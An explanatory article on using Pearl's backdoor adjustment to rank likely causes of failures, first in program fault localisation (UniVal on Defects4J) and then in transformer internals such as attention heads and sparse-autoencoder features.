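# Backdoor adjustment for finding the internal causes of neural network failures

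## What backdoor adjustment is and what it means to localise a failure

Backdoor adjustment is a statistical procedure for estimating how much one variable affects another from recorded data, without running an experiment. It compares cases that differ in the supposed cause but match on whatever influences both the cause and the outcome. The computer scientist Judea Pearl set out the graphical rule behind it in *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (1995). Epidemiologists were already making such adjustments, and the rule gave them a way to decide which variables to adjust for.

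Suppose a language model answers most arithmetic questions correctly but gets one kind wrong. Its developers have logged the model's internal values, called activations, over thousands of runs (a run is one pass of the network on one input) and marked each run as failed or not. To localise the failure is to find which part of the network to inspect or repair. The result is usually a list of units ranked by a score, and inspection starts at the top. A unit is any internal part that the investigator treats as one variable, from a single neuron to the output of a whole layer. People who debug ordinary software call the score a suspiciousness score, and *Improving Fault Localization by Integrating Value and Predicate Based Causal Inference Techniques* (Küçük, Henderson and Podgurski, 2021) bases it on estimated causal effects, with adjustment for confounding.

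A "backdoor" here is a kind of path in a causal graph. The term is unrelated to backdoors in AI security, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model.

### Causal graphs, backdoor paths and interventions

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows run from each variable to the variables it directly affects, with no chain of arrows leading back to its own start. If an arrow runs from A to B, A is a parent of B, and every variable that can be reached from A by following arrows forward is a descendant of A. Drawing an arrow assumes very little, because the effect along it may turn out to be zero. Pearl's *Causal inference in statistics* points out that the strong assumptions are in the missing arrows, because leaving out an arrow means assuming there is no direct effect.

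Suppose a water pump sometimes fails because of hot weather. Its operator has a desk fan and switches it on mostly on hot days. The fan cools the operator but has no effect on the pump. Someone who has only the logs, and doesn't know what the fan is for, wants to know whether it causes the failures. Here the fan is the treatment, T, and failure is the outcome, Y. Heat is a confounder, a common cause of both.

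The graph for this example has an arrow from heat to fan, another from heat to failure, and possibly a third from fan to failure, whose strength we want to find. The path fan ← heat → failure is a backdoor path because it connects the treatment (fan) to the outcome (failure) and begins with an arrow pointing into the treatment. It creates an association between the two that is not an effect of the fan.

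An intervention sets the treatment to a chosen value and lets everything after it respond. Pearl's formal account starts from equations, one per variable, each giving the variable's value from its parents and a random disturbance. The intervention deletes the treatment's equation, puts a constant in its place and leaves the other equations alone. The notation is do(T = t). With the fan, it means that someone takes over the switch and sets it without regard to the weather. The average causal effect is then the difference in average outcome between two settings:

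E(Y | do(T = 1)) − E(Y | do(T = 0))

If Y is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, this is a difference between two failure rates. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (Reddy, Bachu and colleagues, 2023) defines the same quantity for a network's output, with the input features as treatments. In a localisation problem, the treatment is an internal unit instead.

### The backdoor criterion and the adjustment formula

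The pump's logs give P(Y | T = t), the failure rate on days when the fan happened to be on or off. What the investigator wants is P(Y | do(T = t)). Pearl's backdoor criterion says when a set of recorded variables, Z, is enough to get from one to the other:

1. No member of Z is a descendant of the treatment.
2. Z blocks every backdoor path between the treatment and the outcome.

If both hold, then

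P(Y | do(T = t)) = Σ_z P(Y | T = t, Z = z) P(Z = z)

To apply the adjustment, we split the data by the value of Z, find the failure rate among the cases with T = t in each part, and average those rates, weighting each by its part's share of all the data.

The first requirement excludes descendants of the treatment because the treatment may cause failure through them. Holding such a descendant fixed would remove part of the effect being measured.

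To meet the second requirement, Z usually blocks a path by containing a variable on it that sends out one of the path's arrows, as heat does in the pump example. A path is also blocked if it contains a collider, a variable at which two of the path's arrows meet head to head, as long as Z leaves out the collider and all its descendants. Adjusting for the collider opens the path. Pearl's later overview illustrates this with two independent coin tosses. Once you learn that at least one coin came up tails, the result of either toss tells you something about the other. The overview also has a graph in which one variable is a common cause on one backdoor path and a collider on another. Adjusting for it alone closes the first path but opens the second, so the investigator has to adjust for another variable too. For this reason, Pearl warns against the habit of adjusting for everything measured before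 the treatment.

Here is an invented log for the pump, covering 200 days.

| Weather | Fan | Days | Days with a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | On | 90 | 54 | 60% |
| Hot | Off | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| Cool | On | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Cool | Off | 90 | 9 | 10% |

The pump failed on 55 of the 100 days with the fan on and on 15 of the 100 days with it off. That is a raw difference of 40 percentage points, and a ranking by correlation would put the fan near the top. Half of all days were hot, so using the formula with weather as Z gives an adjusted failure rate with the fan on of 0.60 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.35. The sum is the same with the fan off, so the adjusted difference is zero.

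The 40-point difference came from the weights. The raw 55% is also a weighted average of 60% and 10%, but its weights are 0.9 and 0.1 because nine in ten fan days were hot. For days without the fan, the weights are 0.1 and 0.9. The formula changes only these weights, replacing both pairs with each kind of weather's share of all days.

An adjusted estimate can be wrong if the causal graph is wrong. *Causal Inference* (2024), a textbook by the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and James Robins, gives an example with 20 imaginary heart patients. Seven of the 13 who received a transplant died, compared with 3 of the 7 who didn't receive one. After adjustment for whether the patient was in critical condition, both risks are 0.5, so the estimated effect is zero. But if the surgeons also preferred to give hearts to non-smokers and nobody recorded who smoked, the same data could arise even if transplants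 raised the risk of death. Neither more data of the same kind nor any test on the data could show whether adjusting for critical condition is enough, because that would require the outcomes patients would have had under the treatment they didn't get.

### Why the treatment's parents are enough

Finding a valid set by tracing every path through a large graph is laborious. An investigator who has recorded all of the treatment's parents can adjust for those instead.

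The argument is short. Every backdoor path begins with an arrow into the treatment, so the first variable along it is one of the treatment's parents. That parent sends out an arrow of the path, namely the one into the treatment, and so it can't be a collider there. Holding it fixed therefore blocks the path, whatever lies further along. Nor can a parent be a descendant of the treatment, because the graph has no cycles. Both requirements of the criterion are met. (If the outcome were itself a parent of the treatment, adjustment would make no sense, but then the treatment comes after the outcome and has no effect on it. *Separators and Adjustment Sets in Causal Graphs* (2018) treats that case separately.)

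*Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024), another textbook, recommends the shortcut because it requires knowing only the parents, not the rest of the graph. This makes it much easier to use in a system with thousands of variables. But every parent must be recorded. If one is missing, the recorded data may not determine the effect.

### Overlap

A valid set is one of two conditions that the formula needs. The other is overlap, which statisticians also call positivity: for every value z that occurs in the data's population, and for each treatment value t under comparison,

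P(T = t | Z = z) > 0

Among cases with the same values of the adjustment set, the treatment must still take each of the values being compared. The pump log barely meets this condition, because the operator left the fan off on only 10 of the 100 hot days. If a thermostat instead ran the fan on every hot day and never on a cool day, weather would still be the only confounder, and adjusting for it would still block the only backdoor path. But the log would contain no hot days without the fan, so the failure rate on such days, which is needed for the formula, would be zero divided by zero.

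Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, distinguish two ways this can happen. In their example, one combination of background variables contains 15 people who took the action under study and none who did not. People of that kind may be unable to avoid the action, in which case even a larger sample won't fill the gap and the investigator has to change the question or the population. Or one in a hundred of them may avoid it, and the sample happened to include none. A larger sample may then help, as may a statistical model that extrapolates from neighbouring groups, though using the model means assuming it is right. The table looks the same in both cases, so the investigator can only tell them apart by knowing how the data came about.

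An investigator can often see from the data that overlap has failed, but not that a confounder is missing. Overlap is also a separate requirement from having the right graph. Chen and Darwiche (2024), in *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies*, consider a graph with a treatment, an outcome and their common cause, all observed. Even then, the effect is not identifiable without some condition of this type, meaning that two different answers can fit the same data. Overlap as defined above is sufficient. Chen and Darwiche also note that positivity conditions can contradict the assumption that a variable's parents completely determine its value. The units of a neural network are variables of this kind.

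### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has a position in the sequence. The network first turns every token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Elhage and colleagues describe the arrangement that later work assumes in an article in the Transformer Circuits Thread. Each layer consists of an attention part followed by an MLP block (a multilayer perceptron, which is a small conventional neural network). Each part takes its input from the residual stream, a running vector at each position, and adds its output back to it. At any depth, the residual stream is therefore the sum of the initial token vector and the outputs of all earlier parts. After the last layer, a final step converts the stream into scores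 for the next token.

The attention part contains several attention heads that run in parallel. A head reads the residual stream at its own position and at all earlier positions, while an MLP block works on each position separately, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains. Heads are therefore the only parts that move information between positions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives a rough division of roles, in which heads mostly route and combine information and MLP blocks often transform features or retrieve facts. In some models, several "expert" subnetworks replace the single MLP block, and a router selects among them for each token (*Where is the Mind?*, 2026).

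Within a run, influence goes from earlier layers to later ones and from earlier positions to later ones, never backwards, so a causal graph of the computation has no cycles.

### Logging a unit and setting it

Software can log any of these internal values during a run. It can also overwrite a value partway through and let the run continue. Logging gives recorded data and overwriting is an intervention, so they support different claims.

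Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, illustrate the difference using refusal, a model's declining to comply with a prompt. Suppose the activations at some layer predict very accurately whether the model will refuse. The layer still may not produce the refusal, because earlier layers may represent some other concept that affects both these activations and the model's answer, as the weather did in the desk fan example. If an investigator instead replaces the activations and the refusal rate changes, that is evidence that the activations affect refusal, at least on the prompts tried. Joshi and colleagues caution that even this does not show that the investigator has found *the* mechanism of refusal or that the result carries over to new kinds of prompt.

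Backdoor adjustment estimates the effect of an intervention from observational data, so it relies on a correct causal graph and on overlap. In medicine this is often the best anyone can do, because some experiments, such as assigning heart transplants at random, would be unethical. Someone with full access to a network can check an adjusted estimate directly by setting the unit's value and counting the failures.

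## How backdoor adjustment finds faulty statements in a program

Software researchers were ranking suspicious statements automatically before anyone used causal graphs for the task. The usual method is to run a program's tests, record which statements each test executes, and give a statement a high score if its execution correlates with failure. To compute the widely used Ochiai score, researchers multiply the share of failing tests that execute the statement by the failure rate among all tests that execute it, then take the square root of the product.

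Scores of this kind have the same weakness as the raw comparison in the pump log. A correct statement gets a high score if it tends to run whenever a faulty one does. In *Statistical causal analysis for fault localization* (2012), Baah analysed the common scores and concluded that they find the program elements most associated with failure, which are not necessarily its causes. Baah, Podgurski and Harrold (2010) had already proposed to remedy this by applying Pearl's backdoor criterion to a graph derived from the program itself.

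### One regression per statement

That graph is the program dependence graph. It has an arrow from statement A to statement B if A determines whether B runs (a control dependence) or if B uses a value that A computes (a data dependence). A tool can derive the graph from the source code.

For each statement, Baah and colleagues fit a separate linear regression, which Abou Assi, Trad and Masri (2017), in *ACDC*, describe in detail:

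Y = α + τT + βC + ε

Each test supplies one row of data. Y is 1 if the test fails, T is 1 if it executes the statement, and C is 1 if it reaches the condition that directly controls the statement, such as the `if` above it. The term ε is random error. The model assumes a causal graph with only three arrows, C → T, C → Y and T → Y. The only backdoor path is therefore T ← C → Y, and adjusting for C blocks it. The estimate of τ is the statement's suspiciousness score.

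Suppose a billing program has 100 tests, 40 of which call a discount routine. A fault at the top of the routine gets one bill in five wrong. Further down, an `if` checks for a loyalty card, and a correct statement under the `if` prints a thank-you line. The (invented) log looks like this:

| Reaches the `if` | Prints the line | Tests | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 30 | 6 | 20% |
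| Yes | No | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| No | No | 60 | 0 | 0% |

Tests that print the thank-you line fail 20% of the time and all the others fail 2.9% of the time (2 of 70), so in a raw comparison the line appears to raise the failure rate by 17 percentage points. The regression gives α = 0, β = 0.20 and τ = 0.

The fit is exact because the line can't run unless the test reaches the `if`, so only three combinations of T and C occur, and three coefficients can match three failure rates. In such a case, τ is the failure rate of the tests that execute the statement minus the failure rate of the tests that reach the condition but don't execute it.

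Overlap fails here because no test with C = 0 has T = 1. The regression gets around this by assuming that the effect would be the same for C = 0 and C = 1. This assumption is harmless if we interpret τ as the effect among tests that reach the condition, because the program couldn't execute the statement in any other test.

The problem is more serious if every test that reaches the condition also executes the statement. Then T equals C in every row, and no calculation can separate their effects on failure. Abou Assi and colleagues illustrate causal scoring with an example of this type. Every failing test runs a faulty step followed by two correct ones, and no passing test runs any of the three. They argue that a causal method would rank the faulty step highest and the last step lowest. But if the data are coverage records, T equals C in every row of the regression for each correct step, so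 the regression has no unique solution.

In *Matching Test Cases for Effective Fault Localization*, Baah, Podgurski and Harrold (2011) addressed both this lack of overlap and a lack of balance, which occurs when the tests that execute a statement differ in their other coverage from the tests that don't. Their experiments indicated that both problems harm fault localisation. Matching similar tests helped with the lack of balance, and imputing the missing effects helped with the lack of overlap.

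Baah and colleagues tested the original regression on 168 faulty versions of nine programs, and it located faults significantly better than existing correlation-based scores. However, the three-arrow graph omits a lot. Abou Assi and colleagues mention that a test can pass even when it executes a faulty statement, and that a statement's direct control dependence may not be the only source of confounding.

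A small calculator program in *Inforence* (Feyzi and Parsa, 2017) is a good test of the second worry. The program takes two numbers and a code for the operation. Statement 9 should store the larger number but stores the smaller one. The output is wrong only when the user asks for the maximum, because statement 15 then returns the stored number. Six of the 12 tests fail. Ochiai gives its highest score, 0.87, to statement 6, which divides one number by the other, and 0.81 to statements 9 and 15. The division is correct and plays no part in the failing outputs.

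The linear model is wrong in the same way. Every test reaches the conditions above these three statements, so C never varies and τ is just the difference in failure rates. This is 6/8 − 0/4 = 0.75 for the division and 6/9 − 0/3 = 0.67 for statements 9 and 15. The confounding comes from the input numbers. The division runs only if both are positive, and most of the tests with two positive numbers also happen to meet the conditions for failure. A coverage record doesn't contain the numbers, so adjusting for more coverage wouldn't help.

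Feyzi and Parsa attribute the difficulty to combined causes, since the failure requires both statement 9 and statement 15. Their method first looks for groups of statements that are jointly informative about failure, then estimates causal effects only for those. This ranks statement 9 first, with a score of 0.63, and avoids fitting a model for every statement in a large program.

### From coverage to values

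Another response is to log the values that statements compute. Bai, Shu and Podgurski (2017), in *Causal inference based fault localization for numerical software with NUMFL*, estimate how much each numerical expression contributes to errors in a program's output. Their method, NUMFL, groups runs by a propensity score, which measures how likely the expression's value was given the confounders, and fits a regression within each group. In tests on components of four Java numerical libraries, it did better than competing scores. It also worked surprisingly well with failing runs alone. This is possible because NUMFL is designed to use the size of the output error, which can vary among failing runs, unlike a pass/fail outcome.

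CounterFault, which Podgurski and Küçük published in 2020, uses machine learning to predict what the outcome of each run would have been if a variable had taken a different value. Küçük and colleagues used this approach in UniVal and extended it to strings and to the conditions that control branches and loops.

A demonstration of UniVal uses a real bug in Google's Closure Compiler, a program that processes JavaScript. One of the compiler's methods formats error messages and places a caret under the column where the error occurred. It first checks that the column number is less than the length of the line, but the check should have been "less than or equal to". When the two are equal, the program skips the whole block and the caret does not appear.

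UniVal begins by rewriting the program. It turns every condition into an assignment to a new true/false variable, so the faulty check becomes

`P3_0 = (charno < sourceExcerpt.length())`

where `charno` is the column number. The other two checks in the same `if` become `P3_1` and `P3_2`, and the condition of a loop inside the block becomes `P4_0`. Conditions and ordinary variables now have the same form, so a single method can score both.

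Next, a tool puts the program into a version of gated single-assignment form. Programmers often reuse names, as in `x = x + 1`, which would make `x` its own parent and put a cycle in the causal graph. In single-assignment form, each assignment creates a new version of the variable (`x_0`, `x_1` and so on). Where two branches rejoin, a merging function selects the version that applies. The gated form also attaches the condition that determines which version applies, which links that condition to the merged value. Running these functions would be slow, so UniVal only inserts logging calls where they would have been. The logging adds about 25% to a program's running time on average.

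The same tool reads each variable's parents from the code. These are the variables that the assignment uses and the conditions that control it. Küçük, Henderson and Podgurski call this list a causal map in *Artifact for Improving Fault Localization*. The parents are a valid adjustment set by the argument in the previous section, but the variables that an assignment uses also determine its value, which makes the overlap condition hard to meet.

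UniVal then runs the tests and logs the values. If an assignment is in a loop, UniVal keeps only the last value and the matching values of its parents, so a wrong value from an early pass may not appear in that variable's record. If a test never executes an assignment, its value is missing for that test. UniVal drops any variable that takes only one value across all the tests, since there is nothing to compare.

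For each remaining variable, it trains a separate random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. The forest predicts failure from the values of the variable and its parents. Unlike the 2010 linear model, the forest doesn't assume that effects are additive or follow straight lines.

To estimate the effect of setting variable T to the value t, UniVal goes back through the runs, leaves the parents at their logged values, puts t in place of the variable's own value, and averages the forest's predictions:

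Estimated E(Y | do(T = t)) = (1/n) Σ_i f(t, x_i)

Here f is the forest, x_i holds the parents' values in run i, and n is the number of runs in the average. This is the adjustment formula with the forest's prediction in place of the failure rate in each group. Averaging over the logged runs weights each combination of parent values by its share of the data, as P(Z = z) did before.

UniVal repeats the calculation for a set of representative values. For a true/false or categorical variable, these are all the values in the log. For a numeric variable, they are the 5th, 15th, 25th and so on up to the 95th percentile. UniVal clusters similar strings and treats each cluster as a category. The suspiciousness score is the largest difference between the average predicted failure rates for any two of the values. If setting a variable to its three representative values gave averages of 0.02, 0.03 and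 0.30, its score would be 0.28.

If the estimates are noisy, taking the largest difference gives a numerical variable more chances than a true/false variable to get a high score by luck. Ten distinct numbers give 45 pairs to compare, while a true/false variable gives only one.

### The Closure 62 example

The compiler bug is number 62 for that program in Defects4J, a public collection of real bugs in Java programs. Two of its 6,050 tests failed. Ochiai gave the faulty condition `P3_0` the same score as 23 other variables and ranked it 17th. D-Star, another coverage-based score, produced the same ranking.

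UniVal gave `P3_0` a score of 0.086, the highest of any condition and the fifth highest of all assignments. The loop condition `P4_0`, which is correct, came 18th with 0.001. Two logged copies of `charno` would have tied for first place with 0.49, but Küçük and colleagues leave them out of the ranking because they only stand in for the merging functions. A variable like `charno` can have a large effect on failure without being faulty. The caret goes missing when `charno` equals the length of the line, but the repair belongs in the condition that checks it.

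Küçük and colleagues then tested whether the adjustment made a difference. `P3_0` is a confounder for `P4_0` because it determines both whether the loop runs and whether the caret appears. When they removed `P3_0` from the adjustment set of `P4_0` and repeated the analysis, the score of `P4_0` rose from 0.001 to 0.01 and its rank from 18th to 14th, as one would expect if confounding were now inflating the score.

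They also report that the score of the faulty condition, `P3_0`, fell from 0.086 to 0.005 and its rank from 5th to 16th, and they take the two changes together as evidence of distortion from confounding. The change to `P4_0` can't explain this fall. UniVal trains a separate forest for each variable, and the forest for `P3_0` uses only `P3_0`, its parents and the test results. `P4_0` comes later in the program and isn't one of those parents, so altering its model should not change the score of `P3_0`.

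Something else must have differed between the two analyses. It may have been the forests' randomness, since each tree trains on a random resample of the data. With standard resampling and only two failures, about one tree in seven trains on no failing test, so scores could vary from one fit to the next, though it is hard to say whether they could vary this much. Or the second analysis may have removed `P3_0` from more than one model. Either way, the experiment only supports the claim about `P4_0`. If `P3_0` had kept its original score, it would still have ranked well above `P4_0` without the adjustment.

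### Results on 800 faulty versions

Küçük and colleagues evaluated UniVal on version 2.0 of Defects4J, which has 835 faulty versions of 17 programs. They excluded versions with fewer than 20 relevant tests and a few to which NUMFL gave only zero scores, leaving 800. One measure was the EXAM score, the percentage of statements a developer would have to inspect, working down the ranking, before reaching the fault. The other was Hit@10, the number of versions with a fault among the top ten statements.

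| Method | What it uses | Average EXAM | Hit@10 (of 800) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniVal | Values and conditions, adjusted | 10% | 675 | 55.6 s |
| Linear regression of 2010, modified | Coverage, adjusted | 16% | 606 | 44.8 s |
| Ochiai | Coverage | 17% | 518 | 4.4 s |
| D-Star | Coverage | 18% | 521 | 4.4 s |
| NUMFL, variant QRM | Values, adjusted | 18% | 589 | 78.6 s for both variants |
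| Elastic Predicates | Values | 19% | 564 | 13.2 s |
| NUMFL, variant DLRM | Values, adjusted | 22% | 502 | 78.6 s for both variants |
| Predicate Switching | Reruns with altered conditions | 38% | 336 | 660 s |

UniVal's lead was consistent across programs. It lost seven of 119 comparisons of EXAM scores, each against one other method on one program. It ranked a faulty statement in the top five in 627 versions, compared with 489 for Ochiai. Every overall difference was statistically significant.

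Some of the comparisons helped the rival methods, and others put them at a disadvantage. Küçük and colleagues improved the 2010 regression by also adjusting for the variables that a statement uses, and the improved version usually came second. NUMFL had to work with pass/fail outcomes rather than the size of the output error. Predicate Switching, the only method in the table that intervenes, flips the outcome of a condition during a failing test and checks whether the test then passes. It can score only conditions, so for other faults Küçük and colleagues counted the effort of finding the nearest condition. Its poor results are therefore weak evidence against intervention in general, though its running time shows how slow repeated reruns of a program can be.

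It is hard to tell from the table how much of UniVal's advantage comes from adjusting for confounders. Unlike Ochiai, UniVal also logs values and uses a flexible model. It rarely gives two statements the same score, whereas coverage scores can't separate statements that always run together. Running UniVal on all 800 versions with and without the parents in the forests would isolate the effect of the adjustment. Küçük and colleagues tried something like this for one variable, `P4_0` in the compiler example.

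They did, however, study covariate balance, meaning how similar the adjustment variables are in the groups under comparison. They selected 228 versions with a fault in a branch condition and numerical adjustment variables. For each version, they calculated how much the average of each adjustment variable differed between runs where the condition was true and runs where it was false, and then averaged these differences. Faults were harder to find with both UniVal and Ochiai when the imbalance was greater, but UniVal usually still had the lower EXAM score. We would expect this if adjustment helps but doesn't fully compensate for imbalance in the tests. The measure is crude because, as they describe it, it doesn't put variables on a common scale, so a variable with large values could dominate the average.

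### Rare failures and other limits

Two failures are very little data for estimating an effect, and Closure 62 isn't unusual in having so few. In *The Impact of Rare Failures on Statistical Fault Localization*, Küçük, Henderson and Podgurski (2019) examined an earlier release of Defects4J with 395 faulty versions of six programs. Each version had between two and four failing tests on average, depending on the program. For the Closure Compiler, the average was three out of 3,351. The typical sampling error in the two shares that make up Ochiai was between 55% and 92% of the share itself. They warn that with so few failures, an estimate of a statement's causal effect will often be inaccurate, whether or not there is confounding.

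Adding tests seemed to help, since Ochiai's EXAM score stayed the same or improved in 35 of the 40 cases where the researchers merged the test suites of two versions. They concluded that statistical fault localisation is suitable only where people can collect and label a significant number of failures as well as successes, for example when many users report crashes and the software logs its runs automatically.

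Methods may be able to do well on this benchmark partly because every Defects4J bug comes with at least one test that triggers it. Küçük and colleagues suggest that this is why Ochiai found some faults easily despite very imprecise estimates. Most of the tests are also unit tests, which developers write to exercise a small piece of code, so they don't resemble the ordinary use of a program.

To save time when evaluating UniVal, Küçük and colleagues logged only the classes (roughly, the files or modules) that contained the fault. This too made the task easier, because in a real debugging session somebody would first have to work out which class to look in. They also left strings out of the comparison because the competing methods couldn't score them. Both measures assume that a developer works down the list from the top, which real programmers often don't do. Küçük and colleagues say that,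 to their knowledge, no earlier statistical technique finds faults consistently and precisely enough to justify widespread use in industry. They expect developers to use UniVal alongside their own knowledge of the program.

### What the source code supplied

*Applications of statistical causal inference in software engineering* (Siebert, 2022) reviews 25 papers that use Pearl's framework, 16 of which are about fault localisation. Fourteen of those directly extend the work of Baah, Podgurski and Harrold, and ten come from one group of co-authors that includes all three. Nearly all derive the causal graph from the program's structure (one also perturbs the program to see which elements respond), and nearly all check their rankings against known bugs.

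Programmers supply much of what these methods need. A programmer chose to track the column number in a variable and named it `charno`, so the next reader can tell what it holds. If `P3_0` ranks near the top, a developer can read the condition and see that it has the wrong comparison sign. The parents are just as easy to find, because the code shows which variables each assignment uses and which conditions control it. NUMFL, UniVal and the 2010 regression therefore need no statistical search for the graph.

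The outcome is whether a run fails. Each test determines this by running the program on a particular input and checking the result against what the developer intended. Defects4J also includes the change that repaired each bug, so researchers can compare the faulty and repaired code, mark the lines that changed, and see where a method ranked them. They need these repairs to calculate EXAM and Hit@10 scores, and to tell whether UniVal's fifth place for `P3_0` was better than Ochiai's 17th.

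## Choosing a network's units and finding their parents

Whether a neural network's causal graph is known depends on which graph we mean. The *computation graph* shows which values the network uses to calculate which others, and anyone with a copy of the network can read it off exactly. The *active graph* contains only the parents that make a difference on one input. The *feature graph* connects variables that have meanings, such as "inside a quotation". Nobody writes source code for these variables, so investigators have to learn both the variables and the arrows between them, and they can get different answers for the same network.

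### The computation graph

A trained network consists of equations like those in Pearl's causal models, because each neuron's value is a fixed function of values in earlier layers. *Neural Network Attributions* (Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues, 2019) states this as a proposition about feedforward networks, in which values only pass from earlier layers to later ones. The random disturbances in its model affect only the input. They represent whatever produced the input, and they can make parts of it vary together, as neighbouring pixels do.

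Chattopadhyay and colleagues wanted to find the effect of each input feature on the output, so they substituted the hidden neurons' equations into one another until only inputs and outputs remained. We have to keep the hidden units to locate a failure inside the network.

They also dealt with recurrent networks, which feed hidden values back into themselves. The graph of such a network has cycles unless we make a separate copy of each neuron for every time step. Language models need the same treatment when they write an answer, because each token they produce becomes part of the input to the next pass. If we treated a head as one variable for the whole answer, it would be its own ancestor. Using a separate variable for each pass removes the cycle, just as UniVal's `x_0` and `x_1` do for `x = x + 1`.

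A network's architecture determines which arrows are missing from its causal graph, whereas in most applications of causal inference, leaving out an arrow is a risky assumption. A head in layer 20 can't read the output of layer 21, so there is no arrow from layer 21 to that head. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) calls networks complete causal graphs because they fully explain how any valid input becomes an output.

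The computation graph ends at the network's output, but whether that output is a failure also depends on the correct answer. If questions on one topic tend to have unusual answers, a unit that responds to the topic will be associated with failure even if it has no effect on the output. Adjusting for all the unit's parents blocks this path too, because the topic can affect the unit only through its parents.

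An investigator can lose the advantage of an exact graph by drawing a coarser one. *CRAFT* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) traces failures in medical models that read both images and text. Its causal graph has one variable per layer, plus an unobserved confounder with arrows to the layers and the answer. The confounder covers factors such as visual ambiguity and overlapping words, and *CRAFT* uses interventions to get around it. The computation graph has no such variable. An ambiguous image can affect layer 20 only through the image tokens and the layers in between, all of which software can record.

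The number of parents is a bigger difficulty. A head reads the residual stream, so every earlier output in that sum is one of its parents. In a transformer with 36 layers and 32 heads per layer, a head in layer 20 has 628 parents at each token position it can read. These are 19 × 32 = 608 earlier heads, 19 MLP blocks and the token's initial vector (its embedding). At the thousandth token of a text, the head can read 1,000 positions, so it has 628,000 parents. The MLP block in layer 20 reads only its own position but comes after the heads in its layer, so it has 660 parents, made up of 640 heads, 19 MLP blocks and one embedding.

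These numbers depend on what we choose as units. If the whole residual stream at each position is one variable, the head has only 1,000 parents. But each parent is a long vector, and holding these vectors fixed constrains the head just as much as holding the smaller units fixed.

We can easily test a unit's list of parents in this graph by recomputing the unit from the parents' logged values and comparing the result with the unit's logged value. A difference larger than rounding error means a parent is missing or the logging is wrong.

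### The active graph

Few of those 628,000 parents matter much on any one input. Programs have the same property. *Causal Program Dependence Analysis* (Lee, Binkley and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the assignment `c = 2 * a + b % 2` runs only if a condition, `pred`, is true. (The term `b % 2` is the remainder when `b` is divided by 2.) The variables `a`, `b` and `pred` are all parents of `c`. But changing `a` or `b` has no effect on `c` if `pred` is false, and even when `pred` is true, changing `b` affects `c` only if `b` switches between odd and even. The condition acts as a gate, and because it has only two values and UniVal logs it, an investigator can tell in which runs the assignment ran.

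Attention plays a similar role in a transformer. At each position, a head calculates a weight for every visible position and takes a weighted average of the values at those positions. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes a head that helps a small model of Python code close strings. The head attends to the opening quotation mark and copies information about whether it was single or double. The parents that matter are therefore at the position where the string opened, which might be 12 in one program and 30 in another.

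Unlike a branch in a program, an attention weight can take any value between zero and one, so there is no obvious threshold for discarding a parent. Another head described by Gao and colleagues gives nearly equal weight to all earlier positions, because it averages a signal that marks open brackets. On a long input, each weight is tiny, but the result depends on all the positions together. A token can also affect a head by changing where it attends, even if the head copies nothing from that token.

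Two other kinds of gate are closer to those in programs. Some networks set a neuron to zero whenever its total input is negative, and small changes to its parents then have no effect on it. In models with expert subnetworks, a router selects which experts process each token. Its choice is discrete and easy to log, and the experts it doesn't select contribute nothing to the computation for that token.

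We can test an active graph by changing one of the parents it omits for a unit and checking whether the unit changes. The result may depend on the size of the change, because a large enough change can switch a neuron on or redirect a head's attention.

Adjustment pools many runs, so it needs a graph that holds for all of them. One option is to keep every parent that matters in any run, which makes the graph more like the computation graph. Another is to estimate the effect separately among runs with the same gate settings, but this is safe only for gates that the unit can't influence. For example, the unit's value may affect whether a later head attends to its output, so grouping runs by that head's attention could mean adjusting for a descendant of the unit.

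### Learned features and the choice of dictionary

A high score for a neuron is harder to use than a high score for a line of code, because a neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, and spread each concept over many neurons.

Sparse autoencoders are a popular attempt to separate the concepts again. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network, trained on the activations at one place in the model. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write its two steps as

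f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is the vector of activations and f is a list of feature values, usually much longer than x. The function σ makes these values non-negative and most of them zero. The second step rebuilds the activations as x̂, a sum of learned directions, one for each active feature. Training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty for using many features at once. The set of learned features is called a dictionary, and the investigator chooses its size.

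The rebuilt activations never match the originals exactly. Leask and colleagues trained eight dictionaries, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, on one layer of GPT-2 Small. The average squared error fell from 2.72 with the smallest dictionary to 1.14 with the largest. The part of the activations that a dictionary fails to rebuild still affects later layers of the real network, but it doesn't belong to any feature.

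They also checked whether each feature in one dictionary had a close match in another, meaning a feature with nearly the same direction. Of the 1,536 features in their second-smallest dictionary, 657 (43%) had no close match in the smallest, though Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, put the share at about a third. One of the unmatched features responded to the phrase "make sure". The smaller dictionary was noticeably worse at rebuilding the activations where that phrase occurred, so it had lost information rather than represented it with other features. Between two dictionaries of the same size, 94% of features had a match.

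Larger dictionaries may merge the features of smaller ones as well as add new ones. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six features, one for each colour and each shape, and use two to describe a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine, one per combination, so that each object needs only one active feature, which lowers the penalty. In GPT-2, they broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into features for scientists, famous people and Germany, among others.

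Changing the dictionary therefore changes a unit's parents. Suppose we study a later unit that switches on exactly when the object is blue.

| Dictionary | Parents of the unit |
|---|---|
| Colours and shapes separately | Blue |
| All nine combinations | Blue circle, blue square, blue triangle |
| Combinations, but without "blue triangle" | Blue circle, blue square |

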